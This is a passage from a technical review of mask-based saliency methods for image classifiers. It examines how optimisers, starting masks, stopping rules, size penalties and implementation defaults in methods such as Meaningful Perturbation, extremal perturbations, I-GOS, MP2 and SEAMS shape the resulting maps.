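At a learning rate of 0.001, the penalty weight seems to have no effect. This is probably because 100 steps of 0.001 lower a value only from 1 to about 0.9, so no pixel reaches the cut-off of 0.2 and the mask keeps its starting area. Hasany and colleagues chose 0.1 as the best learning rate, but they used the same number of steps for every rate, so 0.01 may just have needed more steps.

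AdamW also pulls every mask value towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and PyTorch's default weight decay of 0.01, a value with no gradient falls from 1 to 0.90 in 100 steps. If 0 means "remove", this adds a hidden pressure to remove more of the image.

### What an unfinished run shows

If a deletion run starts from a mask of all ones and stops after five Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.1, every cell whose gradient consistently pointed towards removal ends at about 0.5. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so a cell ends there whether removing it lowers the score a lot or a little. The map therefore shows which cells had consistent gradients over the first few steps, but little about how important each one is. Plain gradient descent moves each cell in proportion to its gradient, so stopping it early gives something close to an ordinary gradient map.

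Cells without a consistent gradient stay near their starting values, appearing as speckle after a random start and as remnants of the circle after a circular one. The remnants can last a long time because a cell inside the circle that covers no evidence has only the size penalty's gradient of 0.0001 to restore it. If jitter adds random score gradients of about 0.001, the ratio of average to root-mean-square gradient in Adam's formula drops to about 0.1, and restoring the cell takes about 100 steps instead of 10.

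### Choosing a starting mask

Fong and Vedaldi tried starting masks of all zeros, all ones, all 0.5 and random values before choosing the centred circle. They found that the search worked best when the starting mask already covered enough of the object to suppress the score.

A small example shows why the start matters. Suppose an image has two parts, either of which is enough for the label, and mask values $m_1$ and $m_2$ control them. A simple score with this behaviour is

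$$f = 1 - (1-m_1)(1-m_2)$$

The best deletion mask removes both parts. But at the all-ones start, the slope of $f$ with respect to $m_1$ is $1-m_2 = 0$, and the same holds for $m_2$. Removing a little of either part doesn't change the score, so the size penalty keeps the mask at all ones. This is a local optimum, a point that is better than everything near it but worse than a solution further away. A loss with such points is non-convex. Starting from a circle that covers both parts avoids this, because both values are then 0 and restoring either part raises the score sharply. The penalty then restores the cells that cover no evidence.

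A second weakness of the all-ones start in a deletion run is that variable-width blur has zero gradient there. All ones is a more natural start for preservation with a fixed area, as in extremal perturbations, because the score starts high and the area constraint forces the mask to remove part of the image.

A rough calculation supports Bansal and colleagues' objection that the circle favours the centred objects typical of ImageNet. A bird 30 pixels wide at the centre of the image fits in a circle of radius 15 pixels, which covers 1.4% of the image. If the bird is 80 pixels to one side, a centred circle needs a radius of 95 pixels to include it and covers 57% of the image. The optimiser then has to restore nearly all of that area, and any part it fails to restore looks like evidence near the centre. If the object were centred, those unrestored parts would improve the localisation score without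 reflecting anything about the classifier.

Objects in COCO images also tend to be near the centre, as they are in ImageNet. When Fong and Vedaldi plotted the object centres in 8,000 COCO images, the average was within a few pixels of the middle, and the horizontal positions peaked sharply there. One way to test for the bias is to crop the photograph so that the object moves 50 pixels sideways, then run the method again. The highlighted region should move with the object. One can also try circles around several centres and start from the smallest one that suppresses the score.

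A random starting mask doesn't favour the centre, but it makes the map depend on the seed, as the sweeps by Bansal and colleagues showed. Seeds can disagree because an image has several good masks, even when the optimiser works properly. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a search over 5,000 ImageNet images, each divided into a 7 by 7 grid, for small sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one such set, even when any two sets could share at most one patch. The search was a beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at each stage, and it did better than mask optimisation at this resolution. It becomes impractical on fine grids, which have far more combinations.

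In *Diverse Explanations for Object Detectors with Nesterov-Accelerated iGOS++*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2023) deliberately use different starting masks. They divide the mask into a 2 by 2 grid, give nonzero values to one quarter at a time, and run the optimisation from each of the four starts. For a truck and an elephant, the runs found different parts of the object, each of which gave the detector more than 80% confidence. Keeping the best of the four maps raised the mean insertion score from 0.548 to 0.595 on a 100 by 100 mask, but took four times the computation. Some of that gain comes from selection, because they chose the best map by its insertion and deletion scores and then reported those same scores. Even if the four maps were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best would score about one standard deviation above average.

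### Why the mask can get worse again

A longer run doesn't always give a better mask. Adam takes steps of up to about the learning rate $\gamma$, so at 0.1 the mask can overshoot a good value repeatedly. Jitter also changes the loss at every step. If a cell's gradient is equally likely to point either way, after $n$ steps the cell's value ends up about $\gamma\sqrt{n}$ from where it started. For 300 steps, that is 0.17 at a learning rate of 0.01 but 1.7 at 0.1, which is more than the mask's whole range.

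A single unusual gradient can also make Adam change a cell too much. Suppose a cell has stayed at 1 for 300 steps, with only the size penalty's gradient of 0.0001, and one shifted image then produces a gradient of 0.01 in favour of removal. Because the average of squared gradients has been tiny, the fraction in Adam's formula jumps, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the cell falls to 0 in about 14 steps. The large gradient stays in that average and slows the recovery, which takes around 70 steps. Real gradients are less regular, but this may partly explain why the couch mask in Bansal and colleagues' study kept alternating between clean and noisy.

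### When to stop

Most methods stop after a fixed number of steps. This is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't account for how fast the mask converges for each image, and it can end the optimization while an oscillating mask is in a poor state.

Stopping when the loss levels off adapts the number of iterations to the image. Jitter makes single loss values unreliable, so it is better to compare averages, such as the last 20 steps against the 20 before them. A flat loss doesn't prove the mask is good, though. In the two-part example, the loss is flat from the first step. On some images the loss may never settle. Fong and Vedaldi report rare runs that failed to converge because of numerical instability, including one on an image of a holster that even a person would struggle to make out.

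A third rule is to stop when the score reaches a target. Hasany and colleagues use it to build their starting mask, which grows until the network's outline of the object overlaps the original outline with a Dice score of at least 0.9 (1 means identical). The rule works there because the mask starts small and grows gradually. It would be useless for Meaningful Perturbation, because the circular starting mask already suppresses 99% of the score. Even with a different starting mask, the first mask to reach the target may be much larger than necessary, because the size penalty has had little time to shrink it.

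Keeping the best mask so far protects against late oscillation, but the lowest loss in the log may just come from a lucky shift of the image. The default jitter of 0 to 3 pixels in each direction allows only 16 shifts, so the user can save the mask every 10 steps and calculate its exact average loss over all 16. This adds fewer than two forward passes per step on average. For most purposes, it is sensible to set a fixed maximum number of iterations and keep the saved mask with the lowest average loss.

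### Optimisers in use

| Method | Optimiser | Steps | Starting mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation | Adam, learning rate 0.1 | 300 | Centred circle |
| Extremal perturbation | Gradient descent, momentum 0.9 | 1,600 for each area | All ones |
| MiSuRe | AdamW, learning rate 0.1 | 100 | Object and needed surroundings |
| I-GOS | Averaged gradients, line search | At most 15 | All ones |

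Gradient descent with momentum adds 0.9 times the previous step to each new one, so under a constant gradient the steps grow to 10 times their initial size. Unlike Adam's steps, these depend on the scale of the loss. Fong and colleagues double the weight of the area constraint after one third of the run and again after two thirds. A user who stops at step 500, before the first doubling, therefore gets a mask optimized for a different objective, with a quarter of the final weight on area. Their list of settings doesn't include the learning rate, so users have to get it from the code.

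Learning rates can't be carried from one optimiser to another. If removing all 50,176 pixels lowers the score by 1, the average gradient per pixel is about 0.00002. Gradient descent at Adam's rate of 0.1 would then need around 500,000 steps to move a mask value from 1 to 0. *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, the released code for these two methods, sets the step size to 1,000 in an example for VGG19, which is less surprising given this estimate.

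I-GOS averages each gradient over 20 points, which helps the search escape traps like the one in the two-part example. The ordinary slope at the all-ones start is 0. At a fraction $t$ of the way from all zeros to all ones, the slope is $t(1-t)$, which averages about 0.17. This is much larger than a size penalty of 0.0001, so the search leaves the trap. Qi and colleagues prove that the averaged gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary one when the loss is a simple bowl with its lowest point at the fully removed image, so averaging brings no benefit in that case.

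Each averaged gradient $d$ is expensive, so I-GOS uses a line search to get as much as possible out of it. It tries a large step $\alpha$ and shrinks it until the total loss $F$ falls far enough:

$$F(M - \alpha d) - F(M) \le -\alpha\beta\,\|d\|^2$$

Here $M$ is the mask, $d$ also includes the gradients of the penalties, and $\beta$ is 0.0001. If $\alpha$ reaches a lower limit first, the method takes that step anyway, so the loss can still rise. Qi and colleagues tested the line search on VGG19 by replacing it with a fixed step size of 1. The insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.502 on a full-resolution mask and from 0.570 to 0.540 on a 28 by 28 mask. They tried only one fixed step size, so the test doesn't show how well a tuned one would do.

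I-GOS took 13 steps on average with a limit of 15, so many runs probably ended at the limit. Meaningful Perturbation could take up to 500 steps. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in steps, because each I-GOS step calculates 20 gradients, which makes 260 for 13 steps, plus the line search. With 28 by 28 masks, I-GOS took 5.7 seconds per image and Meaningful Perturbation took 14.7.

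Judging by the final losses, Meaningful Perturbation often stops short of the best mask. I-GOS reached a lower average loss at all three pairs of penalty weights that Qi and colleagues tried. At the weakest penalties, the average loss was 0.224 for I-GOS and 0.335 for Meaningful Perturbation. But their insertion scores were nearly equal, at 0.542 and 0.534, so a much lower loss doesn't guarantee a much better map. I-GOS can also stop short of the best mask, and there is no proof that it converges.

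Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020), in *iGOS++*, learn one mask for deletion and one for preservation, multiply the two to get the final map, and require the combined mask to do well on both objectives too. Jiang and colleagues later compared optimisers for iGOS++ on Mask R-CNN, an object detector, with no more than five steps:

| Optimiser | Deletion, 100 × 100 mask | Insertion, 100 × 100 mask | Seconds |
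|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | 0.237 | 0.546 | 115 |
| Nesterov | 0.238 | 0.548 | 62 |
| Adam | 0.300 | 0.433 | 62 |

Nesterov's method, a form of momentum that carries each update a little further in the direction of the last change, matched the line search in about half the time. Adam left scattered noise in the maps. This is expected after five steps, because Adam moves cells with tiny gradients as fast as important ones and has had no time to move them back. The comparison is therefore little evidence against Adam in a run of 300 steps.

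Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network to predict masks instead of optimising a mask for each image. This network processes more than 100 images per second, and users don't have to choose a step count or starting mask for each one. However, they trained a separate network for each classifier, on 250,000 images, and that training has its own learning rate and stopping point.

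### Checking whether a run has converged

The following check uses Meaningful Perturbation's defaults and works best on about 10 varied images.

1. Save the mask every 10 steps. Plot its average loss over all 16 shifts, and its SSIM with the mask from 50 steps earlier.

2. Run the method again with half the learning rate and twice the steps, here 0.05 and 600. A cell with a consistent gradient can travel just as far as before, but random wandering shrinks by a factor of about 1.4.

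3. Repeat both runs with five seeds. With a circular start, the seed only changes the jitter, so a few runs should also start from random values or from circles in other places.

If the loss is still falling at step 300, the run needs more steps. If the loss is flat but SSIM keeps dropping, the mask is oscillating, and a lower learning rate towards the end should help. If the slower runs differ from the original runs more than the original runs differ across seeds, the learning rate is affecting the map.

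When different seeds or starting masks lead to different maps, the final losses help explain why. A clearly higher loss means the run got stuck, so its map should be discarded. If the losses are about equal and each mask also works with a second fill, the classifier probably has more than one sufficient set of evidence, and showing several maps is more accurate than averaging them.

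## Controlling mask size with a penalty weight or a fixed area

Even a fully converged mask can cover 5% of an image or 30%, depending on how heavily the loss penalises size. Meaningful Perturbation controls mask size with a penalty weight. Later methods fix the area, stop at a target score or learn a size budget.

### Why the three terms have no common unit

The loss in Meaningful Perturbation is a weighted sum of a class probability between 0 and 1, a count of removed cells that can reach 784, and a sum of cubed differences between neighbouring cells. With the default weight on the count, each removed cell adds as much to that term as a 0.0001 increase in the class probability adds to the first. Neither the image nor the classifier determines what the weights should be. Fong and colleagues call the three terms "not commensurate" and note that there is no clear way to compare masks made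 with different weights.

A simple model shows what the weight does. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls as $0.9\,e^{-a/0.05}$ when the mask removes the most important share $a$ of the image. The best mask stops growing when one more cell would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

$$a = 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.05 \times 784\,\lambda_1}$$

| Size weight $\lambda_1$ | Share of the image removed | Probability left |
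|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 27% | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 16% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.39 |

The same weight also gives different mask areas for different images. If the probability starts at 0.45 instead of 0.9, the first mask's area shrinks from 27% to 24%. Switching from the probability to the logit has a larger effect, because a logit can fall by 10 or more and the size penalty then has much less influence.

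Real scores don't always fall smoothly as the mask grows. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs that together cover 20% of the image, and the probability stays at 0.9 until the mask hides both. Hiding both adds about $157\lambda_1$ to the penalty, so the best mask hides both dogs when the weight is below 0.0057 and nothing when it is above. No weight gives a mask over just one dog, and close to 0.0057 a tiny change in the weight or the score switches the map between hiding both dogs and hiding nothing.

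This may explain some of the instability of Meaningful Perturbation. *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) compares the new masks with the 2017 ones on about 60 images. Some of the older masks were speckled or missed the object completely, probably in part because of the trade-off between the size and smoothness penalties. However, the model also differs, since the older masks explain GoogLeNet and the newer ones VGG16.

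### A factor of 64 in the size penalty

The penalty on a mask also depends on whether the code sums the mask's values before or after enlarging it to the image's size. With a weight of 0.0001, removing 10% of a 28 by 28 mask adds a penalty of 78.4 × 0.0001, or about 0.008. If the code first enlarges the mask to 224 by 224 pixels, removing the same 10% adds 5,018 × 0.0001, or about 0.50. The second penalty is 64 times larger because each mask cell covers 64 pixels. At that scale, removing 20% of the image adds just over 1.0, which is more than any fall in probability can offset. In the simple model above, summing after enlargement would shrink the mask from 27% of the image to 6%.

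The published formula could mean a sum over the 28 by 28 mask cells or over the pixels of the full image. Fong and Vedaldi apply the penalties to $m$ and use $M$ for the enlarged mask, which suggests the 28 by 28 sum. But they also define $m$ on the grid $\Lambda$, their symbol for the pixels of the full image. Their localisation test used a weight of 0.001. With a sum over pixels, removing just 2% of the image would have added a penalty of 1.0, the highest possible total for the top five probabilities. Masks that small could hardly have covered whole objects, so the sum almost certainly runs over the 784 cells.

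Enlarging the mask weakens the smoothness penalty. A jump from 0 to 1 between two cells becomes eight steps of 1/8. With an exponent of 3, these add up to 1/64 for each row of pixels, or 1/8 for the eight rows that a cell spans. Summing over pixels instead of cells therefore makes the smoothness penalty 8 times weaker and the size penalty 64 times stronger, which changes their ratio by a factor of 512.

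Other people's implementations of the method average the penalties and use different weights. *explain.py*, a PyTorch version for VGG19, averages both penalties over the 28 by 28 mask, with weights of 0.01 for size and 0.2 for smoothness. Removing 10% of the mask then adds a penalty of 0.001, about an eighth of what the published settings add. A jump between two neighboring cells adds about 0.00026, compared with 0.01 in the original. This version therefore allows larger and more ragged masks than the published defaults do.

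In pytorch-mighty's *Source code for mighty.trainer.mask*, the penalties apply to the enlarged mask. Averaging makes the size penalty almost independent of resolution, but if the smoothness penalty is also an average, it is about 512 times weaker than on the small mask. Defaults can also change between releases. In the Python library trw, the default size weight is 0.01 in the stable version and 0.1 in the latest version, while the default smoothness weight is 0.2 in both.

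Printing the size term for a mask that removes everything, with the size weight set to 0.0001, shows how a program computes that term. The result is 0.078 if the program sums over cells, 5.0 if it sums over pixels, and 0.0001 if it takes an average.

### Fixing the area instead

Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations avoid the exchange rate by fixing the area. For an image of $n$ pixels, the user chooses a share $a$, and the method looks for the smooth mask of that area with the highest score:

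$$m_a = \arg\max_{m}\; f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_u m(u) = a\,n$$

This is the preservation game, with the logit as the score. For deletion, the method minimises the score of the image with the masked region removed. A hybrid version maximises the preservation score minus the deletion score.

Gradient descent can't easily enforce an exact area, so Fong and colleagues turn the constraint into a loss. They sort the mask values from smallest to largest, giving $m_{(1)}, \dots, m_{(n)}$, and compare them with a reference list $r$ that has $(1-a)n$ zeros followed by $an$ ones:

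$$R_a(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(m_{(i)} - r_i\big)^2$$

A ten-pixel mask with a target area of 30% might have the sorted values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. These add up to 3, so the mask satisfies a constraint on the sum alone. Its sorted loss is 0.42, because the loss penalizes the top three values for falling below 1 and the other seven for exceeding 0. Setting all ten pixels to 0.3 gives the same sum but a loss of 2.1. The sorted loss controls the area and also makes the mask nearly binary, which erases differences in importance among the kept pixels.

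The method maximises $f_c - \lambda R_a$, so it still uses a weight, $\lambda$. Fong and colleagues argue that the weight has little effect on the result because the user makes it as large as numerical stability allows. In the paper it starts at 300 and doubles twice during the run. A gradual increase makes sense because the sorted loss reinforces the mask's existing ranking. The mask starts at all ones with its values nearly tied, so the first ranking contains little information about the image, and a very strong weight could make that ranking permanent before the score has influenced it.

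To choose the area, the method runs the optimisation separately for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. It then picks the smallest area whose mask reaches a score threshold $f_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(\Phi(x_0; m_a)) \ge f_0\}$$

Fong and colleagues set $f_0$ to the score of the original image. In principle, no mask smaller than the chosen one is sufficient. But if the search chooses a 20% mask, we know only that it found no sufficient mask at 5% or 10%. A sufficient mask might still exist at 12%, or at 10% if the optimiser missed it.

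The score usually rises with the area. Fong and colleagues found that for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, larger masks never scored lower than smaller ones among the areas below $a^*$. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many images have fewer than two areas below $a^*$ and so nothing to compare. The paper's supplement gives the chosen area for 58 images. For 20 of them it is 5 or 10%, which leaves at most one smaller area on the list. For another 27 it is 20%, which allows only one comparison per image.

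### The settings that remain

Fong and colleagues say their innovations "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the code released with the paper, still has many settings, and several differ from the paper:

| Setting | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Target areas | Six, from 5% to 80% | 10% only |
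| Score threshold | Original score | None; the user compares the scores |
| Steps | 1,600 | 800 |
| Learning rate | Not listed | 0.01 |
| Area loss | Sum of squares | Average of squares |
| Area weight | 300, rising to 1,200 | 300, rising to about 4,900 |
| Spacing of mask cells | Not listed | 7 pixels |
| Kernel width | Not listed | 21 pixels |
| Widest blur | Not listed | 20 pixels |
| Jitter | None described | Mirrors the image at every second step |

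The number of steps also controls the final area weight, because the code multiplies the weight by 1.0035 at each step. After 800 steps, the weight has grown by a factor of 16. Doubling the run to 1,600 steps, as in the paper, gives a final weight of about 80,000. The code also scales down each new gradient so that momentum averages the gradients instead of making the steps ten times larger.

The finished mask's area can also differ from the target because the code applies the area loss to a mask that includes a margin around the image. With the default settings, this larger mask is 260 by 260 pixels, so a 10% target allows 6,760 pixels. If they all lie inside the 224 by 224 image, the mask covers 13.5% of it. A mask near the edge has part of its area in the margin, so it covers less of the image. Comparing areas therefore requires measuring the finished mask.

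The kernel from the max-convolution step sets a minimum area for the mask. One fully active cell creates a mark about 46 pixels wide that covers about 1,650 pixels, or 3.3% of the image, so the default mask can't keep a smaller region at full strength.

The area weight also affects the mask's shape. Smoothing leaves a band of intermediate values around every region, and the sorted loss penalises them. The supplement describes this as an advantage because it encourages compact masks. By a rough calculation with the code's defaults, the outline of a round mask covering 10% of the image adds about 2 to the loss at the starting weight and about 31 at the final weight. Top logits on ImageNet are often between 10 and 20, so this is a considerable smoothness penalty. Its effect is probably weaker in practice, because the mask has largely settled by the time the weight is high.

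The claim does hold for the main choice the user faces. Unlike a penalty weight of 0.0001, an area of 20% means the same thing for any image, classifier or type of score. In the example with two dogs, a 10% area can give a mask over one of them, which no penalty weight could do. The drawback is that the mask has to fill the fixed area. If the evidence covers 3% of the image and the target is 10%, the remaining 7% of the mask covers whatever raises the score a little more. The search over areas reduces this problem but takes 9,600 steps per image in the paper's version, compared with 300 for Meaningful Perturbation.

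### MP2: stopping when the probability reaches chance

MP2, the simplified Meaningful Perturbation from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, starts with the whole image visible and a 28 by 28 mask. At each step it computes the gradient for every cell and removes the two cells with the largest gradients, until the class probability reaches chance, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It has no size penalty, total variation penalty, jitter or fixed number of steps. The mask is binary throughout, so the method needs no learning rate. The seed can't affect the map because there is no jitter or random start.

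Agarwal and Nguyen compared MP2 with the original on 2,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 images from Places365, a collection of scenes:

| Measure (lower is better) | Meaningful Perturbation | MP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet | 29.35% | 24.40% |
| Deletion score, ImageNet | 0.165 | 0.153 |
| Deletion score, Places365 | 0.201 | 0.198 |

The localisation gain is 99 images. The gain in deletion score is modest and almost disappears on Places365. The comparison may also make MP2 look better than it is, because the version of Meaningful Perturbation that Agarwal and Nguyen used started from a random mask instead of the circular mask of the published method.

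They call MP2 more reliable, but they did not compare its stability with the original's. Their stability test compares MP2 only with its variant that uses generated content, across masks of 28, 56 and 112 cells per side. Between MP2's maps at these resolutions, the average SSIM was 0.48 and the average rank correlation 0.52, so mask resolution still has a large effect. One reason may be that the mask grows by two cells per step, which is 0.26% of the image on the coarsest mask but only 0.016% on the finest.

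A more serious weakness of the stopping rule is that, for many images, even a full blur doesn't bring the class probability down to chance. The average probability after a full blur was 0.32, and a probability can't exceed 1, so at least 31% of the images must have stayed above chance. On these images, MP2 either removes everything, which is useless as a binary map, or finds a partial mask that lowers the probability more than a full blur does, which may be an artefact. A threshold tied to the score of the fully blurred image, like the 99% rule for Meaningful Perturbation's starting circle, would be easier to reach, but it would add another setting. Chance also depends on the number of classes. With two classes it is 0.5, and the class probability can fall to that level with much of the evidence still visible.

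### SEAMS: learning the size budget

Trędowicz and colleagues let the optimiser adjust the mask's size in SEAMS, their preservation method. Each pixel $u$ has a free number $\ell_u$, which can be positive or negative. The method turns these numbers into a mask in three steps:

$$s_u = \ln(1 + e^{\ell_u}), \qquad \bar{s}_u = \alpha\,\frac{s_u}{\operatorname{mean}(s)}, \qquad M_u = \min(\bar{s}_u, 1)$$

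The first step, softplus, makes every value positive. The second scales the values so that their average equals the budget $\alpha$, and the third clips anything above 1. Suppose four pixels have softplus values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6, and the budget is 0.25. Their mask values are 0.025, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.9. If the last softplus value rises to 7.6, its mask value becomes 0.95 and the other three are halved. Because raising one pixel's softplus value lowers the mask values of the others, most masks end up close to binary without a sorted loss. Clipping can only lower the average, so the budget is an upper limit on the share of the image that the mask keeps.

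The budget starts at 0.25 and changes along with the mask to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|g(\tilde{x}) - g(x_0)\|^2\,\big] + 2.0\,\alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, and $\tilde{x}$ is the masked image after random changes. Because the first term is a squared difference, the mask gains nothing by raising the probability above its original value, and small losses are cheap. A fall of 0.1 costs 0.01, as much as keeping another 0.5% of the image. A fall of 0.2 costs 0.04, as much as another 2%.

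The weight of 2.0 therefore still sets the trade-off between score and size. Its effect doesn't change with resolution, unlike that of the 2017 weight, because $\alpha$ is a share of the image. But it does depend on the output. With the same weight on ViT-S/16, the average budget was 0.017 for a class probability and 0.086 for the network's summary of the image, a list of 384 numbers. Preserving 384 numbers may require more of the image, but the scale of the error also matters. Trędowicz and colleagues call the first term a mean squared error, but their formula adds up the squares without averaging them. The sum and the mean are equal for a single probability but differ by a factor of 384 for 384 numbers. The paper reports no runs with other weights, so it doesn't show how much the choice of 2.0 matters.

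In short runs, the number of steps limits how far the budget can shrink. The budget $\alpha$ is the sigmoid of an unconstrained number (the sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1), and Adam changes that number by about 0.01 per step. Starting from 0.25, the budget can't fall much below 0.17 in 50 steps or 0.11 in 100, and reaching 0.017 takes about 300. This fits what Trędowicz and colleagues found, that longer runs give sparser masks. When they kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's interpolation, the class probability was 79.6% for masks optimised for 50 steps and 73.1% for 500. They attribute the drop to sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels.

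SEAMS fills removed pixels from two sources. One is a copy of the image with a blur of random width between 15 and 25 pixels. The other is a distractor, which is the same image after heavy distortion. The method rotates it by any angle, swirls it, changes its colours, reduces its colour depth or inverts its bright tones, and covers parts of it with grey rectangles. It draws four new distractors at every step. The three parts of the composite have weights that add up to 1 at each pixel:

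$$\tilde{x} = M\,x_0 + \min(1-M, \alpha)\,x_{\text{dist}} + \text{the rest} \times x_{\text{blur}}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the composite before the random changes. Trędowicz and colleagues use the distractor to stop the mask from relying on texture and colour that remain after blurring. The distractor's strength depends on the budget, so a user who changes the budget weight also changes the fill. Where the mask is 0, the fill is 25% distractor at the start but only 1.7% once the budget has shrunk to 0.017. The final mask for a class probability is therefore optimised against a fill that is almost entirely blur.

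### Which settings disappear and which move

| Method | Settings it no longer needs | What determines the mask's size |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | Weights that trade size and smoothness against score | Target areas and score threshold |
| MP2 | Both penalty weights, jitter, learning rate, step count | Stopping probability, fill and mask resolution |
| SEAMS | Total variation weight, coarse mask | Budget weight and, in short runs, step count |

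MP2 removes the most settings, but its stopping rule depends heavily on whether the fill can bring the score down to chance. Extremal perturbations replace the penalty weight, which has no natural unit, with a mask area that people can understand and compare. This is an improvement, although it adds a kernel and a weight schedule. SEAMS adapts the mask size to each image but keeps a penalty weight, which now also affects the fill.

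Users of Meaningful Perturbation can get much of the benefit of a fixed area without changing methods. They can run it with size weights spaced by factors of about 3, such as 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, and record the share of the image each mask removes and the score that remains. They can then choose the mask closest to a target area, or the smallest one that lowers the score enough. If the area jumps from almost nothing to a large region between two neighbouring weights, the image may contain redundant evidence, like the two dogs, and a fixed-area method will show more of the masks between those sizes. The measured area and score belong in the map's caption because readers can interpret them without knowing how the code adds up its penalties.

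## Choosing settings when no correct map is known

A user who replaces the penalty weight with a target area still has to choose that area, the fill, the mask resolution and the number of steps. These settings can't be tuned against correct answers, as a classifier's can with held-out labeled images, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the classifier relies on. Researchers therefore judge settings by how the map looks, how well it matches human annotations, or how the class score changes as pixels are added and removed. Each criterion biases the choice differently.

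### Copying defaults and judging by eye

The easiest choice is to keep the defaults, but these differ between programs and even between versions of one program. The Python library trw includes an implementation of Meaningful Perturbation, and its two documented versions disagree with each other and with the 2017 paper:

| Setting | 2017 paper | trw, stable version | trw, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
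| Size weight | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Smoothness weight | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Iterations | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Blur width | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The documentation doesn't explain the changes between versions. If the code averages the size penalty over the mask, and the class probability falls from 0.9 in the smooth way described for penalty weights, the tenfold increase in the size weight would shrink the mask from 37% of the image to 26%. Anyone who reports "default settings" should therefore name the library and its version.

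Many defaults started as values that looked good on a few images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which uses random masks to explain the similarity a model assigns to two inputs, says that its defaults gave "decent results for our experiments" and that other situations may need tuning. It recommends keeping 40 to 60% of the image visible, because values near 0 or 100% produced noisy patches that didn't match the salient parts of the image. But this judgement assumes that the viewer already knows which parts are salient, and a viewer judging this way would have taken the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" photograph for an error.

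Judging by eye also favours smooth maps, because smoothing removes speckle even when the remaining blob is wrong. In an example from *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, a fine-grained map of a hammer marked the shaft and the outline of the head but little of the head's interior. A smoother map would have covered the whole head, which looks more natural, but viewers would not see that the classifier may need only the outline.

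### Tuning against human annotation

Fong and Vedaldi do not report searching for the size weight of 0.001 or the exponent of 2 that they used for localisation, but they did search for the threshold that turns each map into a box. They tried values from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 on held-out images, separately for each method. They also tried two other kinds of threshold, and the kind made a large difference for some methods. Guided backpropagation had an error of 50.2% with a threshold on the map's values and 42.0% with a threshold set as a multiple of the map's mean. Meaningful Perturbation's error stayed between 43.1% and 44.0%, so the kind of threshold determined which of the two methods had the lower error.

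Fong and Vedaldi didn't expect deletion masks to do especially well on this test, because the deletion game is meant to find the smallest decisive part of the image. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its face, and the face fills a quarter of the box around the dog. A mask covering exactly the face overlaps that box by only 0.25, which counts as an error. To pass, the mask has to grow until its own box fills at least half of the dog's box, so tuning for localisation favours settings whose masks include evidence the classifier doesn't need. If the classifier uses the background, the correct map fails the test even when the settings suit the classifier well.

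Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a more systematic search. They trained a network to predict masks for ResNet-50 instead of optimising a mask for each image. Its objective combined deletion and preservation, with a separate size weight for each. They searched at random over 96 possible combinations, from four values for each size weight and six smoothness weights between 0 and 0.05. Such a search can find values that only work well together, unlike a sweep of one setting at a time. They chose the combination with the lowest localisation error on 50,000 images set aside from ImageNet's training set, and kept the official validation set for the final test.

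For the unmodified ResNet-50, the search gave size weights of 10 for deletion and 1 for preservation, and a smoothness weight of 0.001. The preservation weight was the lowest value tested, so an even lower one may work better. Phang and colleagues reused these weights in later experiments, including a comparison of fills. They found no major localisation gain from blurred or generated fills, but the weights had been tuned for plain removal, which may have put the other fills at a disadvantage.

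Using other criteria would have led to a different choice of network. Among four versions trained on both objectives, one had the lowest localisation error, another agreed best with human annotation at the pixel level, and a third scored best on the saliency metric, which rewards a small crop that the classifier still recognises. Masks trained against a changing pool of classifiers also did better on localisation, but Phang and colleagues warn that such masks may be inadequate for explaining a specific classifier.

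They also scored masks that do not depend on the image. Keeping the whole image gave an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the annotated box) of 59.8, compared with 53.7 for the selected network that explains the unmodified ResNet-50. A central square covering half the image scored −0.09 on the saliency metric, where lower is better, compared with 0.07 for the same explaining network. Tuning on either measure could therefore favour settings that bring the map closer to a fixed shape.

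### Tuning by insertion and deletion scores

Insertion and deletion scores measure the classifier's response, so they don't assume that it uses whole objects. But they can favour a method whose masks were optimised with the same fill used for scoring. Fong and Vedaldi tested which method's maps gave the smallest box that, when blurred, suppressed the class probability. Meaningful Perturbation did best at all four levels of suppression, from 80% to 99%, but its masks were optimised with blur, while most of the competing methods did not use blur.

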